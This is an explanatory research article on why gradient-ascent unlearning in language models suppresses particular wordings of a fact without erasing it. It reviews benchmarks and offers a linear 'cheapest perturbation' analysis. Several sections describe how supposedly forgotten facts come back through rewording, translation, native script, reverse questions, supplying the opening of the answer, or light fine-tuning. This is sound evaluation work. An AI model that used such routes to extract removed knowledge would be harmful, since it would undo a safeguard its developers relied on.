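# The cheapest-perturbation argument for why gradient-ascent unlearning stays tied to wording

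## What does the cheapest-perturbation argument say?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data, without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method for language models is gradient ascent (GA), which changes the model's weights to make chosen texts less probable. This works on those texts, but people can often still get the same fact by asking for it in different words. The cheapest-perturbation argument is one explanation of why.

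*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the example that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947. A model may be given this fact as a sentence ("Stephen King was born in 1947"), as a question ("When was Stephen King born?") or as a multiple-choice item with four years labelled A to D. If someone runs gradient ascent on the sentence alone and stops once the model no longer completes it correctly, neither the training nor the stopping rule involves the other two forms. The model might lose the year in all three forms or only in the sentence. Ye and colleagues found that forgetting often fails to transfer from one form to another.

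According to the cheapest-perturbation argument, a small change to the weights is enough to make the model unlikely to produce a particular sentence, while removing the underlying fact takes a large one, and training stops at the small change. A perturbation is a change to the weights, and the "cheapest" is the smallest. Its size is the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight.

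### Gradient ascent

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and weights $\theta$, the usual training loss is

$$L(\theta, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed. Ordinary training computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and steps the opposite way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, with $\eta$ the step size. Gradient ascent keeps the same loss and flips the sign,

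$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x),$$

for texts $x$ in the forget set, meaning the texts the model should forget. A common variant, GradDiff, adds ordinary training on a retain set of texts where the model's behaviour should stay the same.

Flipping the sign of the gradient reverses the direction of a step, but it does not undo the training run. As Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, each text's effect on the weights mixed with the effects of all the others during training, so one text's contribution cannot simply be subtracted from the final weights. Gradient ascent from those weights follows a new path.

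The new path also has no natural end, because a log-probability can fall without limit and so the loss has no maximum. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) makes this its central criticism of the whole family of methods, arguing that without a target, the optimisation budget decides the outcome. It is easy to train too far. Shankar and colleagues cite a GA run on a model with 2.7 billion parameters in which perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens among which the model is undecided at each step) reached the order of $10^{71}$. By then the model had forgotten everything. So the cheapest-perturbation argument can only apply to runs stopped fairly early.

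*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) introduced gradient-ascent unlearning to language models. Earlier unlearning work on deep networks had mostly made image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats. Jang's team trained GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters with the loss negated on 200-token passages from the models' training data that were known to be easy to extract. The larger models lost little or no general ability.

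They counted a passage as forgotten once two scores fell to the average for text the model had never seen. The first score measured how much of the rest of the passage the model reproduced when given an opening stretch, and the second measured how often its top guess for the next token was right. Both scores concern only the passage's own tokens in their original order, so a model could pass and still give the same information in answer to a question. The test is sensible for stopping verbatim extraction, but much less so for removing a fact.

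### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector. They add to it:

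$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

with $a^\ell$ the attention output and $m^\ell$ the MLP output at layer $\ell$. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

There is a popular way of reading the MLP, which comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constants, its output is

$$m = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

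The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with a set of keys $k_i$. A function $f$ turns each match into a coefficient $c_i$, and the output is the sum of the value vectors $v_i$, each weighted by its coefficient. On this reading, training can suppress a fact either by changing the value vectors that carry it or by leaving those vectors unchanged and reducing their coefficients.

The evidence supports this picture better for keys than for values. In a 16-layer model, human annotators found a recognisable pattern in the texts that most strongly triggered each of 160 sampled keys. But even in the upper layers, a value vector's top token matched the actual next token of its strongest trigger text only about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single value vector in it. So a fact is probably not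 stored as a single entry that training could delete.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

One can also apply the unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, to see which tokens it scores highest at that point. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The first token related to South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first three layers later.

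A model sometimes computes an answer well before it outputs it. An experiment in *TULIP* (2026) used one model that had learned facts about fictitious authors and a second that had not been trained on them. Copying an intermediate vector from the first model into the second was enough for the second model's remaining layers to produce the right token. Those layers could not have supplied the fact, so it must have come from the vector. Unlearning could therefore change how late layers turn an answer into token probabilities without changing how the model computes the answer. Such a change might be called an output-side patch.

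### The four premises

With those parts in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Breaking a fixed set of texts needs no larger a change to the weights than erasing the fact behind them.
2. Gradient ascent finds a change close to the smallest one that breaks the texts.
3. That smallest change is local, in the sense that it alters few of the model's computations, and it sits near the output.
4. Erasing the fact costs much more, because its storage spreads across many weights.

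If all four hold, gradient ascent on the sentence about King ends in a form-specific solution, in which the sentence becomes improbable but the other forms of the fact stay largely usable.

Premise 1 is almost a logical truth. A model with no trace of the fact could complete the sentence only by luck, so any change that erases the fact also breaks the sentence. But "no larger" allows the smallest change that breaks the sentence to be the same size as the smallest change that erases the fact. The argument relies entirely on premise 4 to show that the first is smaller.

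Premise 2 is instead a claim about a training procedure, and it looks like the easiest place for the argument to fail. Gradient ascent may not find a cheap perturbation even if one exists. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several gradient-based methods to make small networks forget one class of handwritten digits. Networks with the same loss on the forgotten class, or with similar weights, could produce widely different outputs. These were tiny image models, so the result only suggests that the same might happen in language models. If many solutions reach a given loss there too, and gradient ascent ends at the cheap one, something about its path must be responsible.

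*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) provides some evidence by testing models at points along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. On a benchmark of news articles, verbatim reproduction fell first and knowledge of the content fell later, a pattern the paper sums up as "first suppress, then unlearn". We would expect this order if suppression takes a smaller change to the weights than erasure does. But the tests follow a single line through a space of billions of dimensions, ending wherever the unlearning run happened to end, so they cannot show that either effect appeared at the smallest change that could produce it.

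Several groups have proposed something like premise 3. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, traced the effect of unlearning mainly to the MLP coefficients in the last layers. They suggested that training changes these because doing so "enables faster adaptation" than rewriting the knowledge itself. They made this remark in passing, and it concerns the speed of adaptation, not the size of the change. They also studied GradDiff and a preference-training method, not plain GA. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the hypothesis that post-training adds shallow circuits that suppress particular responses in particular contexts. This hypothesis covers the premise's claim that the change is local, but not its claim that the change is near the output.

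Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, come at it from single neurons. They scored each neuron's influence on the answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, before and after unlearning. Influence in favour of the answer shrank less than influence against it grew, so the net effect came largely from new inhibition laid over the old knowledge; they describe such unlearning as a shortcut. Their GA model scored zero on the facts it was supposed to forget. After the team fine-tuned it on a tenth of them, it got about 68% of the remaining ones right. Whatever GA had done to those facts, it had not removed them. (The inhibiting neurons need not be near the output, however, and a shortcut need not be the shortest one.)

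The closest published statement of premise 4 is a passage in the survey by Shankar and colleagues. They write that knowledge in a language model is spread over many parameters and contexts, and that gradients on the forget set capture only part of it. Reversing those gradients therefore weakens particular outputs but leaves other routes to the fact open. This comes close to the whole argument, but the passage doesn't compare the weight change needed to weaken those outputs with the change needed to close every route. Knowing that a fact has many routes isn't enough to determine how far the weights must move to close them all.

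Benz and colleagues used causal tracing, a technique for finding the layer whose activations contribute most to an answer, on several wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It pointed to layer 16, layer 12 or layer 20 depending on the wording. They conclude that causal tracing is a poor way to find where a fact is stored. But perhaps different wordings do draw on different layers, in which case erasing the fact in every form is harder than it looks from any one wording.

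Nobody seems to have published the four premises together with their conclusion, so "cheapest-perturbation argument" is a description rather than an established name. Most of the evidence for each step comes from studies of other questions.

### Two meanings of "another form"

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that gradient ascent does not erase the fact, but they don't imply that other forms survive. A small change that falls well short of erasing the fact could still block every way of getting the year out of the model. Premise 3 has to rule that out, and whether it does depends on what "another form" means.

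A change in wording can mean putting the same answer tokens in a new context, such as "1947" as the reply to "When was Stephen King born?". It can also mean using different tokens for the same answer in the same context, such as "nineteen forty-seven" after "Stephen King was born in". The multiple-choice item changes both, since its prompt is new and its answer is a letter.

A patch in the late layers could lower the logit of "1947" whenever the text is about King. This would disrupt the model's answer to the question as well as its completion of the sentence, because both need that token, but it would not affect the spelled-out year or the letter B. A patch that responds only to the phrase "King was born in" would also leave the answer to the question unaffected. Both patches are local and both could be near the output, so we can't tell from premise 3 as it stands which of them to expect.

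Ye and colleagues make a similar but not identical distinction between failures to transfer to a new task format and failures on answer tokens that were absent from the unlearning texts. They treat multiple choice as a test of unseen tokens, reasoning that it differs from their fill-in-the-blank task only in asking for a label. But a multiple-choice question also shows the correct year among the options, and recognising an answer may be easier than recalling it. Another of their tests, which induces the model to give the answer in smaller token pieces, comes closer to changing only the tokens.

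Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so any probability that "1947" loses goes to other tokens in the same context. The loss on a single token $v$ is $-\log p_v$, and its derivative with respect to the logit of any other token $u$ is exactly $p_u$. A gradient-ascent step taken directly on the logits would therefore raise the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely alternatives would gain most, and these include other ways of writing the correct answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports this pattern for negative preference optimisation, a more stable relative of GA. The unlearned model's outputs stayed much closer in meaning to the forgotten text than those of a model retrained without it. In a new context there is no such push, and the effect on "1947" depends on how far the model uses the same weights to process the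 question and the sentence.

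## What happens to other forms of a fact after gradient ascent?

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to measure how far forgetting one form of a fact carries over to other forms. It covers 200 famous people whom the models had learned about in ordinary pretraining. The researchers ran gradient ascent on running text about these people, then asked for facts through direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice items. In a fourth test, they told the model to spell out the answer one character at a time, which breaks it into smaller tokens.

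They scored each answer by the probability the model gave it. In a preliminary experiment, GA cut this probability by 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank items and by only 20.03% on multiple choice. The same two figures reappear in the ORT results for Llama3 8B, so they count as one measurement and not two. The full benchmark adds the other two tests, a second model (Mistral 7B) and a retain set. These are the percentage drops after GA:

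| Test | Llama3, forget set | Llama3, retain set | Mistral, forget set | Mistral, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42.47 | 8.43 | 42.50 | 16.12 |
| Fill in the blank | 48.95 | 20.98 | 41.21 | 15.99 |
| Multiple choice | 20.03 | 8.35 | 3.04 | 1.20 |
| Spelled-out answer | 14.62 | 4.22 | 54.78 | 41.51 |

Part of each drop is general damage, since GA also made answers it was supposed to leave alone less likely. The gap between the forget and retain columns is a better, though crude, measure of targeted forgetting. This gap is 25 to 34 points for the two tests that use the original answer tokens, and 2 to 13 points for the two that don't. General damage also explains the odd Mistral result, where the largest drop was on spelled-out answers, because the model had become much worse at spelling out any answer.

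Guessing sets a floor on multiple-choice scores. With four options, a model that knew nothing would still put about 25% on the right letter. Llama3 fell from 71.5% to 57.2%, so GA removed about 31% of its score above that floor, compared with 20% of the full score. Mistral fell only from 68.2% to 66.1%, a small drop with or without the correction for guessing. Even the rank-one edit that Ye and colleagues propose as a remedy cut the Llama3 figure by just 24.5%.

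The ORT results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GA is tied to exact sentences, and fit better with the idea that it is tied to the suppressed answer tokens. GA's training text contained no question-answer pairs, yet the answers to direct questions became about 42% less likely in both models. Rejection tuning, which trains a model on question-answer pairs to say that it doesn't know, is much more closely tied to its training format. On Llama3, it cut the answer's probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank items and 6% on multiple choice.

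### Rephrased questions and rephrased answers

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods for the same weakness. Several of these methods add training on a retain set to GA or one of its relatives. Their benchmark, UGBench, draws on three datasets: TOFU, which has questions and answers about 200 invented authors; a set of questions about the Harry Potter books; and ZsRE, a collection of facts used to test model editing. They conclude that all existing methods generalise poorly and that unlearned models still recall paraphrased answers. After GA on the TOFU authors, for example, the model gave reworded versions of the correct answer an average probability of 9.5%, or 10.8% when the question was reworded as well.

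The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because there is no baseline for the reworded answers. A model trained without those authors gave the standard answers a probability of about 15% on reworded questions, presumably because any model could guess much of an answer's phrasing. The 9.5% and 10.8% figures might therefore not reflect any memory of the facts.

A bigger problem is that the models forgot very little in many of the runs. After GA was used to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from LLaMA2-7B, the model still gave the original answers to the original questions a probability of 83%. On the Harry Potter questions, the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones by about 93%, whether or not the question was reworded. If a model can still answer the original question, we can't use it to test whether forgetting carries over to a new one. Wang and colleagues adjusted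 the learning rates so that every method preserved a similar amount of general ability, which may have kept the unlearning mild.

Their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, is more useful. GA with retain training left an overlap of 58% on the original questions and 60% on rephrased ones, but 75% on questions that use the fact as a step towards another answer. For example, if the forgotten fact is that Prince Charles's son is Prince William, such a question asks for the birthday of Charles's son. So forgetting carried over almost completely to new wordings but much less to questions with a different answer, though part of that gap may have existed before unlearning.

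Wang and colleagues also propose PERMU, a method meant to suppress every wording of an answer at once. It adds random noise to the vectors for the most sensitive words in a question, usually the subject's name, so that the model fails to recall the fact. The resulting next-token probabilities still reflect grammar and context but contain little of the fact. PERMU then subtracts a fraction of the original probabilities from these and trains the model to match the result. If the original model favoured "soccer" and gave some weight to "football", the probabilities of both go down, even though only one is the listed answer.

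On the same 5% of TOFU authors, PERMU lowered the answer's probability to 39% on the original questions and 32% on reworded ones, compared with 83% and 60% for GA. PERMU caused much more forgetting, but its probabilities are about half of GA's on both kinds of question, so this doesn't show that PERMU is less tied to the wording of the question.

### Changing the question without changing the answer

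Translation separates the two more cleanly, because one can change the language of the question without changing the answer. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, did this with 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models facts in one language, then made the models unlearn them in the same language. They stopped each run once the model had lost at least 95% of the extra probability it gave to correct answers compared with a model that had never seen the facts.

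When only the language of the question changed, unlearning still removed between 91% and 96% of the advantage on average, depending on the method. When the language of the answer changed as well, the figure fell to 82% for SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation (NPO), and to 64% for RMU, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on texts it should forget. One would expect this if forgetting is tied to answer tokens.

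GradDiff, the closest of the three methods to plain GA, did not follow the pattern. Its figure rose to 110%, so the model gave the translated answers less probability than a model that had never learned them. Perhaps GradDiff damaged the other languages more generally. The percentages for translated answers are also sensitive to small changes in probability, because the original fine-tuning had raised their probability by only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.82 for answers in the training language.

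Forgetting can also fail to carry over when the answer tokens stay the same, which the averages don't show. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned an invented author's genre using Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, with the answers in native Hindi script. The answer's probability fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in native script. Since the answer was identical, the forgetting must have depended on the question.

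Unlearning can also fail to carry over from one script to another. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the TOFU forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in native-script Hindi. The script of the question seems to have mattered more than the language.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote up to eight questions about each of several hundred scientific claims. They divided the questions into two sets, unlearned one, and tested on the other. With GradDiff on the model OLMo, exact-match accuracy on computer-science questions fell from 94% to 58% in the unlearned set, but only from 89% to 88% in the other. They take this as evidence that unlearning suppresses surface patterns and leaves the claim itself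 in place.

But the questions about one claim often have different answers. In the published example, one true/false item states the claim correctly and another states it wrongly, so the answers are "True" and "False". If two such items are in different sets, training the model not to say "True" to the first could even help it say "False" to the second. High accuracy on the second set might then come from the different answer, the different wording or both. The results are also less uniform than the summary suggests. Unlearning the second set instead lowered accuracy on that set by about 6 points and on the first by about 16.

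Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question avoids this difficulty because it changes the correct letter but not the content. Paul and colleagues put ten questions into all 24 possible orders. Accuracy fell from 94.6% before unlearning to 47.5% afterwards. If the model had only learned to avoid one letter for each question, it could still have answered correctly in about three quarters of the orders. So the suppression went beyond the letter, although ten questions is a very small sample.

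*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a larger test of the same kind on LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. The model was first trained on each question with its options in several orders, so that it would memorise the content and not just the position of the answer. Of the science questions that it got wrong in the original order after unlearning, it got 25% right in every other order. For a model retrained without those questions, the figure was 6%. On a second benchmark, the two figures were 9% and 7%, almost the same, so the effect also depends on the material.

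### Damage to other facts in the same form

GA often weakens facts with other answers too, which it wouldn't do if it only suppressed particular answer tokens. Sondej, Yang and colleagues found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Italy is Rome", about 75% as strongly. The result appears in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the research they published as *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025).

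Answer tokens alone do not easily explain the details. The unlearned sentence did not contain "Rome", yet "Rome" became less likely, while "Paris" did not become less likely as a completion of "The capital of Italy is". The damage was somewhat stronger for countries nearer to France, with exceptions, and very weak in languages with other alphabets. The group guesses that the model was mostly forgetting how to understand the English word "capital" in this context. This is a single example, and the group's published experiments use models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may store such facts more separately. Whether gradient overlap explains the damage is a separate question.

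Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured both kinds of error in the same model. They used an existing set of questions to unlearn 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After unlearning with GradDiff, direct questions recovered none of the facts. Adding questions that identify the disaster through context instead of by name recovered 12% of them.

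GradDiff left some knowledge of the Challenger disaster in the model, yet made the model much worse at unrelated questions with the same structure. For example, one forget question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and its control is how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Accuracy on such controls fell from 36% to 6%. Accuracy also fell, from 70% to 42%, on questions that share a word with the forget set, such as how deep the ocean is at Challenger Deep.

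NPO did less damage to the controls but was far easier to get around. It left 16% of the facts available through direct questions and 92% through reverse questions, which give the detail and ask for the event. Reverse questions change both the wording and the answer, so they can't show which change made the facts available.

Dependence on the stock phrases around an answer could make forgetting both too narrow and too broad. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found such dependence in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, where they unlearned the full names of TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using GA among other methods. The correct answers had a nearly fixed form ("The full name of the author born in ... is ..."), and unlearning lowered the probability of these template words faster than that of the names.

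They then supplied the opening of the answer and had the model complete it. The model gave the exact name about 90% of the time, even when it no longer gave that name in response to the plain question. Unlearning had mostly damaged the model's ability to start the answer. This is consistent with the damage to other facts, since any fact that uses the same opening loses it too.

Further training gave a result consistent with the argument. After gradient ascent, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions asking for other authors' names, and the forgotten names soon came back. In a heavily unlearned model, training on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered nothing.

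This seems to conflict with the ORT results, in which GA on running text carried over well to direct questions. This may be because GA attaches to whatever the forget texts repeat. Running text about Stephen King has no fixed template, but it repeatedly mentions King and the same few answers. The TOFU questions about names repeat a sentence pattern and change the name every time. The France example has only one sentence, and most of its words would fit a sentence about Italy equally well.

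Yoon and colleagues tested something close to this by rewriting the forget questions in many different structures before running GA. The model then suppressed names and template words about equally. Supplying the opening of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. GA on the more varied questions also did less harm to answers on the retain set. Their overlap with the correct answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after GA on the original questions.

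## Why does breaking one text cost no more than erasing the fact?

Many weight changes would break the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947". Only some of them also break the question "When was Stephen King born?", and fewer still break every form of the fact. Any change that breaks every form also breaks the sentence, so the smallest change that breaks the sentence can't be larger than the smallest one that breaks every form.

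In symbols, let $A_n$ be the set of weight changes $d$ that break forms 1 to $n$ of a fact, and let $C_n$ be the length of the shortest change in that set. Then

$$A_{n+1} \subseteq A_n,$$

$$C_{n+1} = \min_{d \in A_{n+1}} \|d\| \;\ge\; \min_{d \in A_n} \|d\| = C_n.$$

These two lines hold for any model and any measure of size. Erasure also requires that the model no longer encode the fact, because a model can stop expressing a fact in every form and still encode it. So, as premise 1 states, the smallest change that erases the fact is at least as large as the smallest change that breaks all its forms, which is at least as large as the smallest change that breaks one.

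The argument can fail in one case, when "broken" requires a lower probability than a model without the fact would give the sentence. If a model that had lost King's birth year spread its probability evenly over 80 plausible years, 1947 would get 1/80. Starting from a probability near 1, erasure would then lower the log-probability by $\ln 80$, or about 4.4 nats (a fall of one nat divides a probability by $e$, about 2.72). If "broken" means a fall of 10 nats, to about 1 in 22,000, that model would not meet the standard, so erasing the fact would no longer guarantee breaking the sentence. Breaking the sentence could then require a larger change to the model than erasing the fact.

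Gradient ascent can overshoot in this way, as GradDiff did on translated answers in tests by Skow and colleagues. We can rely on Premise 1 only when the stopping rule requires no more than ignorance, as the rule Jang's team used did.

### The shortest change for one text

The inequality doesn't say how large the difference in cost is. To estimate it, treat the model as linear near its current weights. Let $s(\theta) = \log p_\theta(x)$ be the log-probability of a text, which is the training loss with its sign flipped, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the weights. For a small change $d$,

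$$s(\theta + d) - s(\theta) \approx g \cdot d.$$

We want the shortest $d$ that lowers the log-probability by $\delta$, so that $g \cdot d = -\delta$. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so $\delta \le \|g\|\,\|d\|$, and $d$ must have a length of at least $\delta / \|g\|$. It has exactly that length when it points straight against $g$:

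$$d = -\frac{\delta\, g}{\|g\|^2}, \qquad \|d\| = \frac{\delta}{\|g\|}.$$

A small change to the model is therefore enough to break a text with a long gradient. *Cutting Some Slack for SGD with Adaptive Polyak Stepsizes* (Gower, Blondel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction for ordinary training, where the aim is to bring the loss on one example to zero. The paper connects it to "passive-aggressive" algorithms, which leave a model alone when it gets an example right and otherwise make the smallest change that corrects it. Unlearning has the opposite aim, but the geometry is the same. The first step of gradient ascent also points along this $d$, but a whole training run may not end at the shortest change.

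Each weight moves in proportion to its own entry in $g$, so a layer's share of the change's squared length equals its share of $\|g\|^2$. The late layers therefore change more only if the gradient is larger there. Confining the change to those layers adds a constraint, so it can't make the shortest sufficient change any shorter. If the late layers held 80% of the squared gradient, a change confined to them would have to be $1/\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 1.12, times as long.

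Minimising Euclidean length favours spreading a change across many weights. Moving one weight by 1 has the same length as moving a hundred weights by 0.1, but if all the weights have equal gradients, the second change has ten times the effect. This counts against premise 3, that the smallest change is local. A change to many weights could still alter few of the model's computations, but that would have to result from the network's structure, not from minimising length.

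The linear approximation is poor for facts that the model knows well. Suppose only two tokens compete for a position and the correct one has a probability of 0.999. At first, lowering its logit reduces its log-probability by only about 0.001 nats per unit, so the linear estimate of the change needed for a 10-nat fall is 10,000 units. The true figure is about 17, because the gradient grows quickly as the probability falls. The formula can therefore overestimate the perturbation needed to break a memorised text by a factor of several hundred.

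A linear approximation can stay accurate throughout training in very wide two-layer networks with suitable starting weights, according to *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021). The survey also describes another limit of wide networks, with smaller and perhaps more realistic starting weights, in which the networks behave quite differently. The linear results below are therefore best read as illustrating how the costs relate to each other, not as estimates for any actual language model.

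### Breaking several forms at once

Suppose $n$ forms of one fact have gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, all of length $\|g\|$, and every pair has the same gradient overlap $\rho > 0$, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. We want the shortest change that lowers every form by at least $\delta$.

Add up the requirements. If $g_i \cdot d \le -\delta$ for every form, then the sum of the gradients, $S = g_1 + \dots + g_n$, satisfies $S \cdot d \le -n\delta$. By the same argument as before, $\|d\| \ge n\delta / \|S\|$. The squared length of $S$ contains $n$ terms equal to $\|g\|^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms equal to $\rho\|g\|^2$, so

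$$\|S\|^2 = n\,\|g\|^2\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

A change pointing straight against $S$ lowers all the forms equally and reaches the bound. Dividing its squared length by the squared length for one form gives

$$\frac{C_n^2}{C_1^2} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If the gradients were identical ($\rho = 1$), the smallest perturbation that breaks every form would be the same size as the smallest one that breaks a single form. If they were perpendicular ($\rho = 0$), its squared size would grow in proportion to the number of forms, $n$. For any overlap in between, the ratio of the two squared sizes rises with $n$ and levels off at $1/\rho$.

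The same overlap determines the carry-over. The shortest change for form 1 alone is $-\delta g_1 / \|g\|^2$, and its effect on another form $j$ is

$$g_j \cdot d = -\delta\,\frac{g_j \cdot g_1}{\|g\|^2} = -\rho\delta.$$

So each of the other forms falls by $\rho\delta$. The table shows this for ten forms and a fall of 10 nats, using two illustrative values of $\rho$.

| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.05$ |
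|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest change that breaks all ten forms (one form = 1) | 1.64 | 2.63 |
| Fall in each other form when the change targets only one | 3 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Limit of the length as the number of forms grows | 1.83 | 4.47 |

In the first case, the three-nat drop would take a form from a probability of 0.9 to about 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the second. So at an overlap of 0.3, breaking one text this thoroughly would practically break the others as well, even though breaking all ten equally takes a 64% larger perturbation. After a gentler run that lowered the trained text by only 2 nats, to a probability of 0.12, the other forms would still be at about 0.49. Whether the result looks form-specific therefore depends on both the overlap and how far the run goes.

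In the linear picture, other wordings of the fact survive because their gradients overlap little with the gradient of the trained text. The same small overlap means that breaking all the wordings takes a large change to the weights. The cheapest-perturbation argument suggests that the others survive because this change is large, but both follow from the small overlap. If erasing the fact takes a larger change than breaking one text, that difference is good evidence that unlearning carries over poorly to other wordings, though not a separate cause of it.

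Real gradients also differ in length, so the carry-over depends on the direction. From form 1 to form 2, it is $\rho\delta\,\|g_2\|/\|g_1\|$. With an overlap of 0.3 and a second gradient four times as long as the first, a fall of 10 nats in form 1 would mean a fall of 12 in form 2. The two question sets used by Paul and colleagues showed a similar asymmetry in accuracy, which is only loosely related to log-probability.

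### The shared part of the gradients

Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, derive the same kind of minimum for the opposite task, teaching a model a fact. Their method presents each training question as text, as speech and as an image of the printed words, always with the same target answer. In their analysis, each form's gradient is the sum of two parts,

$$g_i = a + e_i,$$

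where the content direction $a$ is common to every form of the fact and the surface direction $e_i$ depends on how that form presents the question. They assume that $a$ is perpendicular to every $e_i$. If the surface directions are also perpendicular to each other and equal in length, $\rho$ is simply the content direction's share of the squared gradient:

$$\rho = \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|e\|^2}.$$

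At an overlap of 0.3, when the trained sentence falls by 10 nats, 3 of them come from movement along the content direction and 7 from movement along the sentence's own surface direction. Only the 3 carry over to a form with an unrelated surface. The same split explains the limit of $1/\rho$. A change along $a$ alone lowers every form equally, and its squared length is exactly $1/\rho$ times that of the shortest change for one text. The squared length needed to lower every form therefore never exceeds this, however many forms there are.

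Kulshreshtha and colleagues also allow a paraphrase to keep part of the original's surface direction. If a paraphrase keeps half of it and has a content share of 0.05, it falls by 5.25 nats when the original falls by 10. A form with the same content share that keeps none of it falls by 0.5 nats. Light rewording should therefore escape unlearning less often than a change of task format. Using a single value of $\rho$ for all forms obscures this difference.

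The proof that adding a form never reduces the pull towards shared content also shows when the pull stays the same. The shortest change that works for all the forms stays the same length only if the shortest change for the existing forms already changes the new one by the required amount. Otherwise it gets longer. Adding forms to the training data should therefore make unlearning carry over better to forms outside it.

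This held for both teaching and editing facts. Adding one paraphrase of each training question raised recall on reworded questions from 42% to 55%, and the success rate of edits on them from 62% to 87%. In unlearning, adding a paraphrase left the forgetting score at 13.8, while adding the speech and image versions raised it to between 27 and 55, depending on how the three were weighted. The larger figure varied a great deal between runs. But the score compares the model with one trained without the facts, and it uses the original questions, so it doesn't measure whether forgetting carries over to new ones.

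### Keeping other texts unchanged

Nothing so far protects the rest of the model's knowledge. According to *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in generative models, gradient ascent may harm performance on retained data when the forget gradient has a large component along the retain gradient. The natural remedy is to forbid updates along the retain gradient.

Let $r$ be the gradient of a retained text's log-probability, and require $r \cdot d = 0$, so that the change leaves that text alone to first order. Remove from $g$ its component along $r$:

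$$g_\perp = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r.$$

For any allowed change, $g \cdot d = g_\perp \cdot d$, so the earlier argument holds with $g_\perp$ in place of $g$. The shortest change is $-\delta g_\perp / \|g_\perp\|^2$, with length $\delta / \|g_\perp\|$. With several retained texts, $g_\perp$ is $g$ minus its component in the space spanned by all their gradients. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result that, among steps of a given length that do not affect the retain set, the step along the projected gradient makes the most progress on forgetting.

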